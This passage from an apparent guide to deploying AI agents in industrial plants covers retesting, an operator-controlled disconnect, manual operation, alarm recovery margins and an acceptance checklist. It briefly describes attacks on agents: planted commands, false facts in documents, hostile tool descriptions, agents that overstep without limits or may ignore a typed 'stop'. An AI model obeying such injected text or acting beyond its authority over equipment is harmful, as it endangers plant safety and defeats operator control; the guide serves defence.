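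Someone also has to read the logs, ideally watching for trends. If the agent's corrections have averaged 0.3 °C for months and then rise to 1.5 °C, an engineer should find out why, even though each is still within a 2 °C band. An increase in refusals by the gateway would be another warning. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI system. Engineers should choose these before start-up, when nobody yet depends on the agent.

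Few plants can rely on their existing security tools to do this. According to Help Net Security, only 18% of respondents to the SANS survey were very confident that their OT tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack.

### Changes that require a new test

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and plant. The table lists changes that should trigger a new test.

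| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model or model version | Models differed widely in Shah's test of planted commands | All tests, including attacks |
| Standing instructions | A coding agent overstepped more often without stated limits, as Qu and colleagues found | Tests for overreach and refused actions |
| Tool or tool description | A provider can change either one without notice | Tests of tool choice and of hostile descriptions |
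| Source of documents, or memory | A false summary can outlast the note it came from | Tests with hidden instructions and false facts |
| Recipe, sensor or equipment | CISA warns that process changes can make a model less accurate | Tests of limits, alarms and response times |

CISA wants operators to test first on dedicated equipment, then on a realistic system outside production, and only then in the plant. For the tank, engineers could first run the agent on saved cases, then connect it to a spare PLC with a simulated tank. In the plant, they could record its proposals for a few weeks without showing them to operators.

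A small change may not justify the roughly 300 cases needed to show a failure rate below 1%. At the same confidence level, 59 independent cases without a failure would show a rate below 5%, which is enough to catch a badly broken update but not enough for an agent that writes to equipment.

### Who can disconnect the agent

The operator on shift should be able to disconnect the agent at once, without asking a manager or the vendor. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, and a plant could easily take that long to find someone with the authority to act.

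The stop switch has to work outside the model. An operator could close the agent's conduit at the gateway, which also withdraws its credentials. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window is not a substitute, because the model may not act on it.

Disconnecting the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has written 78 °C to the PLC, the PLC will keep holding 78 °C after the agent is gone. The stop procedure for the tank is therefore to disconnect the agent, then restore the recipe's setpoint and confirm it on the PLC. An approved routine needs its own safe stopping point, since it may be dangerous to halt a cleaning cycle with the tank half full of chemicals.

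For this reason, software may automatically cut off the agent but should not automatically shut down the process. Walid Dimachkie of the security vendor Appgate made a similar point about automatic responses in OT. His reason was that the affected process could be a base's supply of clean water (MeriTalk).

Reconnecting the agent should take longer than stopping it and require approval from an engineer who has checked the logs, memory and documents. A phone call shouldn't be enough, because plant staff often approve remote access once they recognise a caller's voice, according to Help Net Security, and one in five SANS respondents had encountered social engineering that used deepfakes.

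### Running the plant by hand

Operators will hesitate to disconnect an agent if the plant can't run without it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agency suggests training them to check the AI's output by other means, including separate sensors and their own senses.

Many organisations already seem poorly prepared to operate manually for long. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. This is the respondents' own estimate, and few of them may have tried it for two full days. Some of the other 85% could presumably keep going at reduced output.

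A plant can lose an agent without having to switch to manual operation. If only the tank agent is suspect, the operator enters the recipe's setpoint and the PLC still controls the temperature. If the supervisory software is suspect too, someone can set the temperature at a panel beside the tank, provided the plant has kept one. A person has to work the steam valve and watch a thermometer only if the PLC cannot be trusted.

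That last case takes a lot of staff. If one person could mind five tanks, a plant with 50 tanks would need ten people on each of six eight-hour shifts to last 48 hours. A plant can find out whether it has enough people by occasionally running a few tanks by hand. Regularly running batches without the agent takes much less effort and would show whether operators can still choose a setpoint themselves.

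### Whether an alarm leaves enough time

Even a well-trained operator needs time to act. The recovery margin is the time or physical room that remains between an alarm and the harm. Recovery works only if

time from alarm to harm > time needed to respond

Suppose a product held at 70 °C spoils at 78 °C and the tank warms by 1 °C per minute. An alarm at 73 °C leaves five minutes, which is enough if the operator and the steam valve together take four minutes to respond. An alarm at 76 °C leaves only two minutes, which is too few. A fixed alarm at 80 °C, the top of the tank's normal range, would sound two minutes after the batch had spoiled.

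Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, tested how often attacks on control systems use up this margin before anyone detects them. They used a miniature factory and two simulated processes, one chemical and one for water treatment, all with real PLCs. Their program searched for attacks that stayed within the permitted limits until an alarm sounded. At that point, the attacker lost access and the normal recovery procedure began.

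In one case, a water tank had a capacity of 100 units and an alarm at 90. By the time recovery began, the level had reached 96 and was rising by 1.5 units a second, and the inlet valve took three seconds to close:

96 + 3 × 1.5 = 100.5

The tank overflowed although the alarm and the response both worked as designed. Recovery would have had to begin before the level reached 95.5.

In 392 of 517 attack scenarios (76%), it was already too late to recover when the alarm sounded. The median margin at detection was 5 seconds in the factory, 7 in water treatment and 18 in the chemical process. The recovery procedure could not restore safe operation in time in 222 of the 392 scenarios, and it created a new hazard in the other 170. For example, extra cooling and venting in the chemical process could overload the equipment that neutralises toxic gas.

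The program looked specifically for this kind of failure, so the 76% is not an estimate for attacks in general. Two other attack-generating tools produced this failure in only 7% and 8% of their scenarios. The testbeds had no separate safety system, which might have prevented some of the harm. On the other hand, software carried out the recovery steps, and a person would often take longer to start them.

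Better detection alone did not solve the problem. When Abbas and colleagues repeated the 392 cases with two published detectors, one acted in time in 28% of them and the other in 20%. Earlier alarms, slower equipment movements and additional recovery steps helped more, cutting the number of unrecoverable cases from 392 to 111. Earlier alarms can also mean more false ones, so engineers have to weigh late alarms against false ones when they choose the threshold.

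The researchers also analysed the steam boiler of a commercial fertiliser plant, using its control program and 12 days of records without touching the running equipment. In the simulated attack, the alarm and recovery procedure worked correctly, but the water level kept falling until the boiler's protection system forced an emergency shutdown. The plant's engineers confirmed the weakness, added earlier intervention and checks that valves respond, and now regularly inspect the equipment needed for recovery.

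For the tank, engineers should measure how long the response takes from the worst state the agent could cause, with the usual night-shift staff on duty. If the response takes longer than the margin, they can move the alarm, lower the permitted heating rate or keep the agent from writing setpoints.

### Acceptance checklist

An agent that fails any of these tests should drop to a lower authority grade or stay disconnected until it passes.

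| Requirement | How to test it | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant knows every path from the agent to the equipment | Work outwards from the PLC, and try to reach it from the agent's computer during an outage | Respondents didn't know whether 26% of operating AI systems could write to controls (Help Net Security) |
| A read-only agent cannot write | Attempt a write with the agent's own account | Almost every *PLCBench* agent that could read from a PLC could also write to it |
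| A false document cannot put a wrong setpoint into the PLC | Add false facts to test notes, as well as hidden commands | False facts were the most successful attack in the tests by Watson and colleagues |
| False or old readings do not lead to a harmful action | Shift and replay readings, then adapt the attack to the detector | Adapted attacks often got past a detector that had stopped the fixed one, as Arunkumar and colleagues found |
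| A check outside the agent rejects 78 °C for a 70 °C recipe | Send that value by every route, including the operator's screen | Joo and Kim's program often had to refuse commands, although nobody had attacked the agents |
| Operators notice wrong proposals | Insert wrong proposals that cannot reach the equipment | LLM explanations can make false readings sound routine, as Raval and colleagues found |
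| A changed model or tool cannot enter service untested | Alter a tool description and confirm that the agent refuses to start | Public tool servers often change under the same identifier, according to Kraishan |
| The shift can disconnect the agent and carry on | Do it at night, restore the setpoint and finish the batch | Only 15% of survey respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd) |
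| Alarms leave enough time to recover | Time the full response from the worst state the agent could cause | 392 of 517 scenarios were already unrecoverable at the alarm (Abbas and colleagues) |
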